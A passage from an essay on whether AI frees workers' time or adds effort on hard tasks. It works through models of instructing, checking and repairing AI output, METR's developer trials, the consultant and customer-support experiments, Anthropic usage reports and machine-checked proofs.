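Over a longer period, firms can also change how they divide work into jobs. A broad job requires more skills and so a higher wage, while dividing the work among several people creates more hand-offs. AI can make both broad and narrow jobs cheaper, so Demirer and colleagues do not predict which will become more common. For example, a firm might employ one worker to check a long chain of steps done by AI, and that worker could be less skilled than the people who used to do those steps.

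Gans describes a similar choice for a hospital where AI begins to read scans. The hospital could give radiologists a broader role that combines consulting with other doctors and overseeing the AI, or it could split these duties between a senior clinician and a specialist who monitors the system. In a more formal paper, *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026), Gans finds that redesigning roles can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to include the automated task.

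The economists describe a less skilled worker doing the checking, while Simkute and colleagues describe an overburdened evaluator doing the same job. The economists' account is realistic when a fault is obvious to anyone who looks, such as a blank field in a form. Simkute and colleagues' account is more realistic when finding a fault takes as much knowledge as doing the work, as with a legal argument that overlooks an exception.

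### When the freed hours are worth less

In the lawyer example, the gain shrinks quickly under less favourable assumptions. In the table below, tiredness means each hour of strategy after the fourth adds only half as much quality, and supervision means the lawyer spends two hours a day managing the machine.

| | Quality of review | Quality of strategy | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 4 | 4 | 16 |
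| Machine, all freed hours go to strategy | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Machine, freed hours can't go to strategy | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Machine, tiredness | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| Machine, supervision | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| Machine, tiredness and supervision | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Weaker machine, tiredness and supervision | 3 | 5 | 15 |

No single problem makes the lawyer less productive than before, but a few moderate ones together do.

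Automation may save a smaller share of the hours than the share of cases it handles. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) points out that a high success rate on routine cases does not show whether the remaining cases take more work than average. Suppose an office handles 90 routine cases of 6 minutes each and 10 exceptions of an hour each. Automating every routine case removes 90% of the cases but only 9 of the 19 hours of work.

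People may also be unable to redirect the time they save, like the air traffic controllers whose conflict-detection aid did not lighten their other duties, or they may prefer to spend it on something else. In *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, Gans (2026) imagines a software engineer who saves time on documentation and routine debugging and spends it refining a tool they enjoy working on. Gans shows that jobs with identical payroll records can differ in both the hours people work and the tasks they spend them on, so employers and researchers who look only at payroll could easily miss these differences.

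Demand sets another limit. Imas gives the example of a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each can make ten but customers want no more calculators than before, the firm needs only one worker. The other nine lose their jobs, so they can't use the freed time for other work at the firm.

Sometimes people need the routine work to do the rest well. In *Workflows and Automation*, performing one task makes a worker more productive at related ones. Automating the first few tasks in a closely related group then adds little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing some of them to maintain their ability at the others. This implies that the gains could come later, once machines can do nearly the whole group. Lee and Seppelt make a similar point about operators who lose practice.

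A University of Hong Kong business case describes iKang, a Chinese provider of medical check-ups where the freed hours did seem to go to harder work. AI took over the first reading of scans, and radiologists turned to checking and to more complex cases. Missed diagnoses and misreadings fell, and the firm says customer complaints fell by about half, from a small base. But the AI read scans about as well as the most senior radiologists, and a senior radiologist then reviewed its reading. Better first readings and the added review could explain the improvement even if nobody benefited from having more time.

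The original example assumes that the lawyer does not tire and is as effective in the eighth hour of strategy as in the first. Many people would find that hard to believe of their own work. Routine tasks can be a rest from difficult ones, and a day without them has fewer natural pauses. If so, an hour of easy work is worth more than its output, and the basic O-ring model leaves out part of what is lost when that work is automated.

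*Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (Valenzuela-Stookey, 2025) models a firm whose workers know better than it does which tasks they would rather do. Automating one task makes the others cheaper for the firm to get done when this gap in knowledge is small, but can make them more expensive when it is large. The result is theoretical and doesn't measure fatigue, but it shows that freeing workers from one task doesn't necessarily make them more willing to do another.

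**Supervision.** The O-ring model assumes that a worker spends no time on a task once a machine does it. That assumption is reasonable for a dishwasher, but much less so for a tool whose output someone has to specify and check. In the example, supervision would cancel the gain completely only if it took all four hours the machine saved.

Estimates of AI's savings often leave out human supervision. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) criticise the widely repeated claim that AI models do professional tasks about a hundred times faster and more cheaply than people, because it counts only the cost of running the model and omits the work of specifying the task, checking the result and putting it to use. They also find that people's work clearly shifts towards checking in experiments, but that this shift is barely visible so far in labour-market data.

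### What would favour each side

Both sides expect people to spend a larger share of their time on hard tasks, so surveys that find this shift are not evidence for one over the other. Higher pay is weak evidence too, since it could reflect more valuable work or a more unpleasant job.

A better test would give some workers AI for their routine tasks only, and have everyone do the hard tasks without it. This would separate the benefit of having more time from any direct help from AI on the hard tasks. The results would support the economists' view if the workers with AI spent more time on the hard tasks and did them better, without reporting more strain per hour. If their hard work did not improve despite the extra time, or got worse late in the day, the focus mechanism would be weaker than Gans and Goldfarb suggest.

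That experiment would miss some of the added effort that Simkute and colleagues describe, because part of it comes from using AI on the hard task itself. A direct comparison would support the stronger sense of polarisation if the same hard task took longer or felt more demanding with AI, counting prompting and checking, particularly if easy tasks became quicker for the same people.

Field data could also help if firms collected more than payroll records. Gans recommends measuring how long workers spend on each task before and after a firm adopts AI, how well they do the remaining tasks, and what they report about the intensity of their work and their well-being. Such data might well show that workers do better work but are more tired. The economists would then be right about the output and the human factors researchers about the strain, and whether the workers were better off would depend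 on their pay and hours.

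## When checking costs more than doing the work

Whether AI frees any hours at all depends on how long people spend instructing it, checking its output and putting right what it got wrong. Suppose someone gives a whole task to an AI tool, checks the result, and repairs it if it has failed. The expected time is

T = I + C + p × R

where I is the time spent instructing the tool, C is the time spent checking, p is the chance that the output fails, and R is the time a repair takes. The tool saves time if T is less than U, the time the task takes without AI. The invented numbers below, in minutes, lie behind the 6-minute easy task and the 260-minute hard task in the earlier example of a 40-hour week.

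| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Instructing (I) | 2 | 20 |
| Checking (C) | 2.5 | 120 |
| Chance of failure (p) | 5% | 50% |
| Repair (R) | 30 | 240 |
| Expected time with AI (T) | 6 | 260 |
| Time without AI (U) | 30 | 240 |

In both columns a repair means starting again by hand, so R equals U. The tool saves time only if its success rate is higher than (I + C) / U, which is 15% for the easy task and about 58% for the hard one. A 20% success rate is therefore enough to save time on the easy task, but even 50% is too low for the hard one.

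Small changes can reverse the result for the hard task. If the person can fix a failed output in 120 minutes instead of starting again, the expected time falls to 200 minutes. If they spend an hour debugging it before giving up, as some early Copilot users did, the expected time rises to 290 minutes. Halving the checking time to 60 minutes lowers the required success rate from 58% to 33%.

Some hard tasks are quick to check. Finding out why a program crashes may take a day, but running it once may be enough to show whether the fix worked. AI is therefore most likely to add effort to tasks that are hard to check as well as hard to do.

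### Errors that checking misses

So far the formula assumes that the person notices every failure. If they miss a fraction m of the failures, and each missed failure later costs L minutes to put right, the expected time becomes

T = I + C + p × [(1 − m) × R + m × L].

Suppose a missed error in the hard task adds 20 hours. The expected total is then 308 minutes with a careful two-hour check that misses 10% of failures, and 362 minutes with a quick 30-minute check that misses 40%. The quick check is better only if a missed error adds less than 14 hours. People also make mistakes without AI, so a fair comparison has to count those too. If 2% of work done by hand contained an error that added 20 hours, the expected time for the unaided task would rise from 240 minutes to 264.

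With the quick check, the worker's own time averages 122 minutes, about half the time the task takes by hand. The other 240 minutes are the expected time lost to missed errors. If a colleague or client has to deal with those errors, the worker will think AI has halved the time the job takes, although the total has gone up by half.

### Why anyone would use a slower tool

A worker who could foresee that checking and repairing AI output would take longer than doing a hard task by hand would not use AI for it. AI can still add effort if workers misjudge how long checking and repair will take, or if their employer tells them to use it. They may also have to check output that someone else generated. A colleague who spends 20 minutes getting a draft from an AI can leave a reviewer with two hours of checking.

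A good decision to use AI can look like a misjudgement when the attempt fails. At a success rate of 70%, the hard task takes 212 minutes on average, so using AI is the right decision, but three times in ten the task takes 380 minutes. Some people may also knowingly use AI when it is slower because they find it less tiring.

### The Novelty Bottleneck

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, offers a more general model of the human effort that AI-assisted work requires. It treats a task as a series of decisions. Some are "novel", meaning that the AI can't reliably predict what the person wants, and the rest are routine. The person has to specify the novel decisions, verify the output, correct the errors, and break the task into pieces that the AI can handle. In symbols,

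H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where H is human effort, E is the number of decisions, ν (the Greek letter nu) is the share that are novel, and the other three terms are the costs per decision of verifying, correcting and breaking up the task.

The model makes five assumptions:

- The decisions are roughly independent of one another.
- Each decision is either novel or routine, and the novel share stays constant.
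- Verifying requires a person to inspect at least part of the output.
- The person knows from the start what they want.
- The AI doesn't learn during the task.

A task twice as long therefore takes twice the human effort, however good the AI is. Liang admits that this is "essentially bookkeeping", because the assumptions already contain it. So the paper's simulations check the arithmetic but can't show whether real work behaves this way.

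For task polarisation, the size of the multiplier matters more than the straight line. In the table below, 1 is the effort of making a decision without AI. The weaker AI gets 95% of routine decisions and 30% of novel ones right. The stronger AI gets 99% and 70% right, catches 80% of its own errors, and needs less checking. Liang simulated all three cases for the weaker AI and the 30% case for the stronger one. The other two figures for the stronger AI follow from the same settings.

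| Share of novel decisions | Effort with weaker AI | Effort with stronger AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 30% | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| 80% | 1.99 | 0.92 |

The weaker AI polarises work in the strong sense. It cuts the effort of a mostly routine task by more than half and doubles the effort of a mostly novel one. Once about 37% of a task's decisions are novel, it adds more effort than it saves. With the stronger AI, that threshold rises to about 87%, and even the mostly novel task takes slightly less effort than it would by hand. But the stronger AI still saves far more effort on routine work, so novel work takes up a larger share of a person's remaining effort, which is the composition effect.

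Liang also distinguishes tasks by how fully a machine can check the output. The next table gives the human effort per 100 decisions under Liang's formula, assuming that 10% of decisions are novel in routine tasks and 80% in novel tasks, and that automatic checking is either complete or absent.

| | Machine can check | Person must check |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly routine | Bug fixes: 4 | Standard reports: 17 |
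| Mostly novel | New algorithm with a set of tests: 18 | Research strategy, product strategy: 87 |

A novel task with automatic checks takes about as much human effort as a routine one without them. The AI can test its own attempts and try again, so the person inspects less and corrects fewer errors. Liang argues that some effort remains because testing whether an answer is right doesn't reveal what the right answer is. A company can test whether its payroll program calculates bonuses according to the rules, for example, but someone still has to decide what the rules should be. The figures show less remaining effort than this argument implies, because their formula also cuts the effort spent on novel decisions by up to 80% when checking is automatic.

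The model could fail if decisions aren't independent, since one high-level instruction may settle many smaller ones. It could also fail if the AI learns from the person's first few corrections and needs fewer instructions later. Liang considers this the most likely way for the model to fail.

The model's assumptions about checking also favour AI. Checking a decision takes the same effort however novel the task is, and with the weaker AI this is only 5% of the effort of making the decision by hand. Most of the extra effort on novel work comes from correcting errors. The human factors researchers expect checking to get harder as the work does, so the model may underestimate the problem that concerns them.

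Reliability also changes how often a person has to check. If each step is 95% reliable and the person wants at least an 80% chance that everything since the last check is right, they have to check every 4 steps. At 99% they can check every 22 steps, and at 99.9% every 223. Liang emphasises that the number of checks still grows with the length of the task. But for someone doing a task of fixed length, a fiftyfold drop in the number of checks is likely to matter more.

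### METR's randomised trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known measurement of whether AI slows skilled people down. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited 16 developers who contribute to large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. When they could use AI, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Anthropic's models from before mid-2025.

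Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had done so by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had forecast time savings of nearly 40%.

This is close to the misjudgement the formula requires. The developers could stop using AI whenever they liked, so, as Becker and colleagues point out, anyone who noticed it was slowing them down should have done so. Several developers said that taking part in the experiment had sometimes led them to overuse AI, though the data show no clear effect of this. They ranked tasks reasonably well, since AI caused no slowdown on those where they had forecast the largest savings, but they used it on too many of the others.

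Screen recordings show that, with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share sitting idle. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and about 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Three-quarters said they read every line of generated code, and all of them said they had to modify it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the changes and doing the work by hand.

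A 19% slowdown turns a two-hour task into one of about 143 minutes. Reviewing took 9% of that, or 13 minutes, which is a little over half of the 23 extra minutes, and the developers also saved some time on coding. So the trial doesn't show that reviewing alone took longer than the work it replaced. The slowdown came from reviewing, prompting, waiting and idling together. However, the 9% may understate the time spent checking, because it excludes testing and debugging, some of which must have been on code the AI wrote.

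The trial also fits task polarisation less well than its headline result suggests. AI slowed developers more on the kinds of task they knew well and could do from memory, which were presumably easier for them. Polarisation predicts the greatest loss on the hardest work. Liang attributes the slowdown to the tasks being new to the AI, whether or not they were new to the developer. That is plausible, since the developers relied on unwritten knowledge, such as why an odd-looking line of code had to stay to support older software. But the trial did not measure how new the tasks were to the AI.

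The study also did not measure strain. One developer said that working with AI "felt like less effort", while another noticed no difference. After the study, 69% of the developers continued to use Cursor. Some of them may have accepted slower work because it was less demanding.

### The February 2026 update

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, using newer tools, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, concluded that its data were an unreliable guide to what AI was doing for developers. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, and together they worked on more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), the estimates changed as follows:

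| | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% slower | 2% to 39% slower |
| Returning developers | 18% faster | 38% faster to 9% slower |
| New recruits | 4% faster | 15% faster to 9% slower |

Both later intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference. The bigger problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Developers who ran several AI agents at once, or did other work while an agent was busy, also found it hard to say how long a task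 had taken.

Most of these problems excluded the people and tasks that AI probably helped most. METR therefore thinks the estimates are likely a lower bound on the real speed-up, and that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier.

TFD's (2026) reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimates that AI made developers 6% faster overall, 12% faster on tasks where they had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% faster on the rest. A task on which someone can save an hour must be fairly long, so this is evidence against polarisation, but it is weak, partly because TFD chose the one-hour threshold after finding that it brought out the difference. A crude adjustment for the missing tasks and developers raises the overall estimate to about 20%, using assumptions that TFD deliberately chose to favour AI.

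### What METR has found since

In surveys, people report much larger gains. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had affected their work. Their median answers were that they worked three times as fast but produced only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. METR suspects that people fill part of the saved time with tasks that were not worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard that matters little to the project.

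Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, distinguish the gain on the tasks people used to do, the gain on the tasks they do now, and the gain in value, and show that the three can differ widely. Someone who asks workers only how much faster they are may mistake the gain on current tasks for the gain in value. The gain on earlier tasks would be the most useful for studying polarisation, because it keeps the task the same.

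METR also doubts the survey's figures because participants in its first trial had overestimated their time savings by about 40 percentage points. Its own staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people claimed that AI had increased the value of their work at least tenfold on two or more measures. METR could inspect the public output of two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating.

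METR's most recent experiment, a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), avoids the problem of people choosing their own tasks by giving everyone the same one. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which means giving an AI model further training. METR randomly gave them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the result that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

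This is what the formula predicts when a better model fails less often or needs less instruction. The pilot compared two models with each other, so it doesn't show how either compares with working alone. But Fable 5 would have saved people time over working by hand unless Opus 4.6 made them take nearly twice as long as they would by hand. The task was also unusually easy to check, since anyone can read off a program's running time.

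The same limitation applies to METR's study of Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks there and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI help. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine it. The study covers a whole company's progress, so it can't show how much effort any one researcher spends on a hard task.

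### If evaluation becomes cheap too

The argument so far is based on the assumption that a person does the checking. AI that makes work easy to produce might also make it easy to check, which would remove the bottleneck. Hill examines this possibility in *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026). Jev is a model from TypeSafe AI that returns quick decisions, such as a score or a yes or no with a probability, for other software to act on. TypeSafe named it after William Stanley Jevons, the economist associated with the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase its total use.

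Hill suggests the same could happen to evaluation. A firm that used to check one transaction in ten could check all of them, or judge a proposal by twenty criteria instead of three. He presents this as a hypothesis that would fail if firms had little use for more evaluation, or if reviewing the results cost more than producing them.

By this formula, automatic checking could make using AI faster than doing the hard task by hand. Suppose an automatic checker, such as an AI code reviewer, rejects 80% of failed outputs and never rejects a good one, and the AI tries again until something passes. Half of all attempts succeed and a tenth fail but pass the checker, so one in six of the outputs that reach the person is faulty. The person's expected time falls from 260 minutes to 180, compared with 240 by hand. They still spend two hours checking, but have to start again only one time in six instead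 of half the time.

A second automatic checker whose mistakes were independent of the first one's would reduce the faulty share to one in 26 and the expected time to 149 minutes. Most of that time is the person's own check, so people would be strongly tempted to skip it. If a careful human check misses 10% of failures, as before, then without any automatic checkers it is worth doing whenever a missed error would be worse than losing about 8 and a half hours. With two automatic checkers, that threshold rises to about 62 hours. On these assumptions, automatic checking would free people from checking most ordinary work, but not work where an error could be very harmful.

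Adding more checkers helps less than one might expect. Hill cites a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine leading AI models judging together provided about as much information as two independent votes. If each checker caught 80% of failures, nine independent checkers would miss about one failure in two million, while two would miss one in 25. A firm that counts nine similar verdicts as nine independent opinions will stop checking much too early.

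Easier evaluation can also create work. If a firm has 10,000 transactions and its software flags 2% of those it examines, checking a tenth of them gives people 20 cases to look into, while checking them all gives people 200. The firm may well catch more fraud, but its investigators will be busier. Someone also has to choose the criteria for the automatic checks, supply the evidence and handle the exceptions. Hill distinguishes evaluating whether something meets a criterion from judging which criteria matter. Liang makes much the same point about the effort of specifying what one wants.

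Recent results suggest that evaluation has become easy for some kinds of work but not for others. METR (2026) called Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on verifiable tasks. But when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on ordinary office tasks from the research group Epoch AI, none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On such tasks, models are still likely enough to fail that someone has to check their output, and there may be no automatic test for it.

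## Whether AI now helps with hard tasks as much as easy ones

Much of the evidence for added effort comes from tools that could complete only a few lines of code. One objection is that task polarisation describes weak tools and fades as models take on complex work. A model that can do the hard parts of programming might make them easier for programmers, which autocomplete could hardly have done.

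Critics of the polarisation thesis could claim that hard tasks no longer take more effort with AI than without it or, more strongly, that AI now saves at least as much effort on hard tasks as on easy ones, so that polarisation has stopped or reversed. Testing either claim requires results sorted by difficulty. Researchers have measured difficulty by experts' judgement, the rarity of the problem, the time a task takes and the schooling it requires, and these measures often conflict.

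### The consultants of 2023

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, reports a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's consultants below management level. The paper has since been published in *Organization Science*. The researchers randomly gave each consultant GPT-4, GPT-4 with a short course on prompting, or no AI. Of the consultants, 385 developed and marketed a new shoe through 18 small tasks, such as listing ideas and drafting a press release. The other 373 advised a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth.

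The researchers designed the two assignments to be about equally complex for a consultant. In pretests, GPT-4 did the shoe tasks well from simple prompts. The researchers intended the brand task to be one GPT-4 would fail. The spreadsheet seemed to give a clear answer, but interviews with company insiders contained details that changed it, and GPT-4 got the answer wrong if a consultant just pasted everything in.

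| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: quality, out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe: share of tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe: minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand: correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand: minutes | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand: coherence, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

With AI, consultants finished the shoe tasks about 25% faster and produced better work, but they were 19 percentage points less likely to give the right answer on the brand task.

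The brand result is better evidence of overreliance than of AI making hard work harder, as it is often cited, because the consultants with AI spent less time on the task. In all three groups, consultants spent 43 to 45 minutes per correct answer, calculated by dividing the minutes by the share of correct answers. AI therefore saved almost no time per correct recommendation, and someone would still have had to find the wrong ones. That would not have been easy, because graders who did not know the right answer found even wrong recommendations more coherent when AI had helped.

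The two assignments were similarly difficult for people but had opposite results, so a task's difficulty for a consultant was a poor guide to whether GPT-4 would help. Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one task outside the model's ability. They also chose it for that reason, so the experiment can't show how much of a consultant's work resembled it. A model from late 2026 might well solve that task. Better models leave fewer tasks out of reach, but the consultants had trouble because they couldn't tell which tasks were beyond GPT-4.

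### Common and rare problems in customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer support agents as a large software company gradually introduced an AI assistant. The tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, suggested replies during live chats, which agents could edit or ignore. With it, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Those with less skill or experience gained the most, about 30%, while the best agents became slightly faster but gave slightly worse service.

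Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the largest gains on moderately rare problems. If AI mainly lightened easy work, the gains should have been largest on the most common ones. Agents could already handle the problems they saw every day, so the tool added little there. They had little experience with moderately rare problems, but the tool had learned from enough past chats to help. For the rarest problems, the tool had too few examples and sometimes made no suggestion.

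Rarity is only a rough measure of difficulty, because a rare problem can be simple once someone knows the answer. But a rare problem is hard for an agent who has never seen it, and here the tool made such problems easier. The rarest problems didn't get easier, which fits the milder version of polarisation. They probably didn't get harder either, since the tool made no suggestions for the agent to check. A general chatbot, by contrast, will usually produce an answer whether or not the answer is good.

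The study also found that customers became more polite and asked for a supervisor less often, and that fewer new agents quit. These results are indirect evidence that the job as a whole became less draining, but they do not separate hard problems from easy ones.

### Complexity and ambiguity

*AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments on generative AI and sorts them by task complexity. It classes a task as complex if it scores high on at least three of four measures: how much specialist knowledge it requires, how ambiguous its goal is, how much its parts depend on one another, and how much context it needs.

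Over 70% of the experiments tested simple tasks. In the few that tested complex ones, people with AI still worked faster and generally did better work, with exceptions such as the brand task. That counts against the idea that AI helps only with easy work. The reviewers concluded that ambiguity affected AI's usefulness more than complexity did.

One of the experiments they reviewed, by Haslberger and colleagues, gave 1,041 working-age people in the UK three tasks. ChatGPT improved quality most on a comprehension task that was complex but had clear answers, and least on an ambiguous policy assessment. But as with the consultants, a large time saving did not mean a large improvement in quality. ChatGPT saved people the most time on the policy assessment, 235 seconds, compared with 134 on editing an email and 101 on comprehension.

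Schwarcz and colleagues had 127 law students do six legal tasks, using AI for some of them. AI helped most on the most complex task, which had a clear structure. Results varied more on an ambiguous assignment, and some strong students did worse with AI.

Ambiguity makes it hard to tell the AI what to do, and then to judge whether it has done it, because the user isn't sure what a good answer would look like. The evidence is still thin, though. It comes from a handful of trials, and ambiguity is one of the four components of the reviewers' measure of complexity, so they could not cleanly compare the two.

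The review also includes a fairly clear case of AI adding effort, on a task the reviewers class as simple. Agarwal and colleagues asked 227 radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays. The AI, an older system that classifies images, was more accurate than about three-quarters of the radiologists. But when the radiologists could see its predictions, they took longer and were no more accurate on average. A radiologist who doubts a prediction can do little except study the X-ray again, so checking the prediction takes about as much effort as making the diagnosis without it.

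### Newer experiments

Two papers from 2026 give more direct evidence against polarisation. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), people did short tasks at two levels of difficulty, with or without AI. AI made the difficult tasks 26 seconds faster but made no detectable difference to the time spent on the easy ones. People had expected it to save 69 seconds. The paper suggests that on easy tasks AI saved effort without saving time.

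*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), which has a very similar design, reports that AI significantly reduced mental effort on 17 of 24 tasks. If half of the 24 were difficult, AI reduced effort on at least five difficult tasks. This is valuable because few studies measure strain. But the tasks took minutes, so even the difficult ones were far easier than writing a legal brief or a large program. The 26-second saving is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 49 seconds.

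A task's difficulty also depends on who is doing it. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) describes a randomised trial of tools that turn written prompts into designs. Product managers saved time on the less complex tasks, while professional designers saved time only on the most complex one. Designers can probably do a simple layout so quickly by hand that AI saves them little time. Managers find the same layout hard, so the tool helps them, but they may not know enough to direct it through a complicated design.

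### Time saved and success at Anthropic

Anthropic has published much larger samples of everyday use. Its January 2026 report *Economic primitives* (Anthropic (2026)) covers conversations from November 2025, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had Claude estimate how long each task would take a person with and without AI, whether the AI had succeeded, and how many years of schooling a person would need to understand the request.

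By these estimates, AI made high-school-level tasks 9 times faster and college-level tasks 12 times faster. It succeeded at 66% of college-level tasks, compared with 70% of tasks that required less than a high-school education. Anthropic concludes that more complex tasks still gain more after accounting for the failures.

That conclusion depends on how much time a failed attempt wastes. Suppose each task takes an hour by hand, and a person whose AI attempt fails has to start again without AI. The easier task, at 9 times the speed and 70% success, takes 6.7 minutes plus 30% of an hour, or about 25 minutes. The harder task, at 12 times the speed and 66% success, takes 5 minutes plus 34% of an hour, also about 25 minutes. Under these assumptions, AI helps as much with the harder task as with the easier one, but not more.

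Claude's success depends more on a task's length than on the schooling it requires. When businesses used Claude through their own software, it succeeded at about 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45% of those that would take five hours or more. Success fell to 50% at about 3.5 hours. In ordinary chats, success fell much more slowly, and Anthropic extrapolates that it would reach 50% at about 19 hours. Anthropic's explanations are that people in a chat can break a long task into steps and correct Claude along the way, and that they tend to bring tasks they expect it to handle.

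Both explanations complicate the claim that AI now helps with hard tasks as much as easy ones. If AI succeeds at long tasks because people guide it, some of its success comes from human effort. If people avoid tasks where they expect it to fail, the hardest ones are missing from the data. A 50% success rate is also low for work people have to rely on. Margondai and colleagues cite Ord's analysis of METR data, which found that the tasks a model completes 80% of the time are only about a quarter as long as those it completes half the time.

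Another report, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), suggests that people stay heavily involved in demanding work. It matched conversations to the occupations whose workers normally do such tasks. Users took 1.53 times as many turns in the best-paid third of occupations as in the worst-paid third, and Claude produced 1.34 times as much output per turn. A typical conversation in the best-paid group therefore gave the user about twice as much to read and required more instructions.

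These figures are very uncertain. A model estimated the time savings without observing the work, and the schooling needed to understand a request is not the same as how hard it is to carry out. The success rates also predate several generations of Claude, so they probably understate what current models can do.

### What managers would hand over

Even if AI can help with complex work, firms may not use it that way. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms and asked them to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity. Half read about standardised tasks, such as maintaining data, and the others read about tasks that required judgement and knowledge of context, such as preparing individual recommendations. Both descriptions said entry-level employees could do the work.

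Managers rated how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring someone, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was about 3.2 for standardised tasks and about 0.5 lower for complex ones. They also rated human review of AI output as slightly more important for complex tasks. The difference was only 0.15 points because they already rated the importance of review at 4.3 for standardised tasks.

The managers were answering a hypothetical question, but unfamiliarity with AI is unlikely to explain their caution, since two-thirds of them used it at least several times a week. If they act as they said, firms will automate standard work first and leave more of the complex work to people. That would produce a composition effect even where AI could have helped with both kinds of work.

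### The minimum spanning tree

Research in mathematics and theoretical computer science includes far harder tasks than these. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Suppose linking towns A and B costs 3, B and C costs 4, and A and C costs 6. The cheapest network uses the first two links and costs 7. To check this, it is enough to see that the unused link costs more than either of the links it could replace.

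Computer scientists spent decades looking for an algorithm that finds such a tree without making random choices, in time proportional to the size of the network. Suppose an AI model produces the main ideas for one, and a few researchers then verify, simplify and clarify them.

AI would then have done the part people had found hardest, which is the opposite of what Bainbridge saw in process plants. The researchers would have moved from producing to evaluating, as Simkute and colleagues would expect, but it would be odd to say this made the task harder. After decades of failed attempts, even months of checking would be worthwhile.

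Checking the algorithm would still be much harder than checking the three towns. A researcher could run it on a million networks and confirm every answer, but that wouldn't show that it works on all networks or that it always finishes in time. Someone has to follow a proof to confirm those things, and few people know enough to do that. Simplifying and clarifying the proof also makes it easier for others to check.

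This example leaves out the failures. If only one AI proof in 20 were correct, and an expert needed two days to judge each one, the expert would spend an average of 40 days for every correct proof, 38 of them on incorrect proofs.

### Why machine-checked proofs change the cost

A proof checker can remove most of those 40 days. In a system such as Lean, the author writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language. A small program then checks whether each step follows from the rules and the earlier steps, and rejects the proof if any step does not. The AI can keep trying until a proof passes, so a person never has to look at the failed attempts.

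People also don't have to read the successful proof to know that it is valid. They do need to check that the formal statement of the theorem and the definitions behind it express what they meant. The proof may run to many thousands of lines while the statement takes up a page, so some of the hardest intellectual work can be among the quickest to check.

The remaining check still matters because if the definition of running time left out some of the algorithm's steps, Lean could accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. A valid proof may also be so hard to follow that readers can't tell why the theorem is true, so people may still want to simplify and clarify it.

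The method works only where someone can state exactly what counts as correct. That is possible for a theorem and for some software, but much harder for the consultants' brand recommendation, where the right answer depended on how to interpret a few remarks in an interview.

### Three kinds of difficulty

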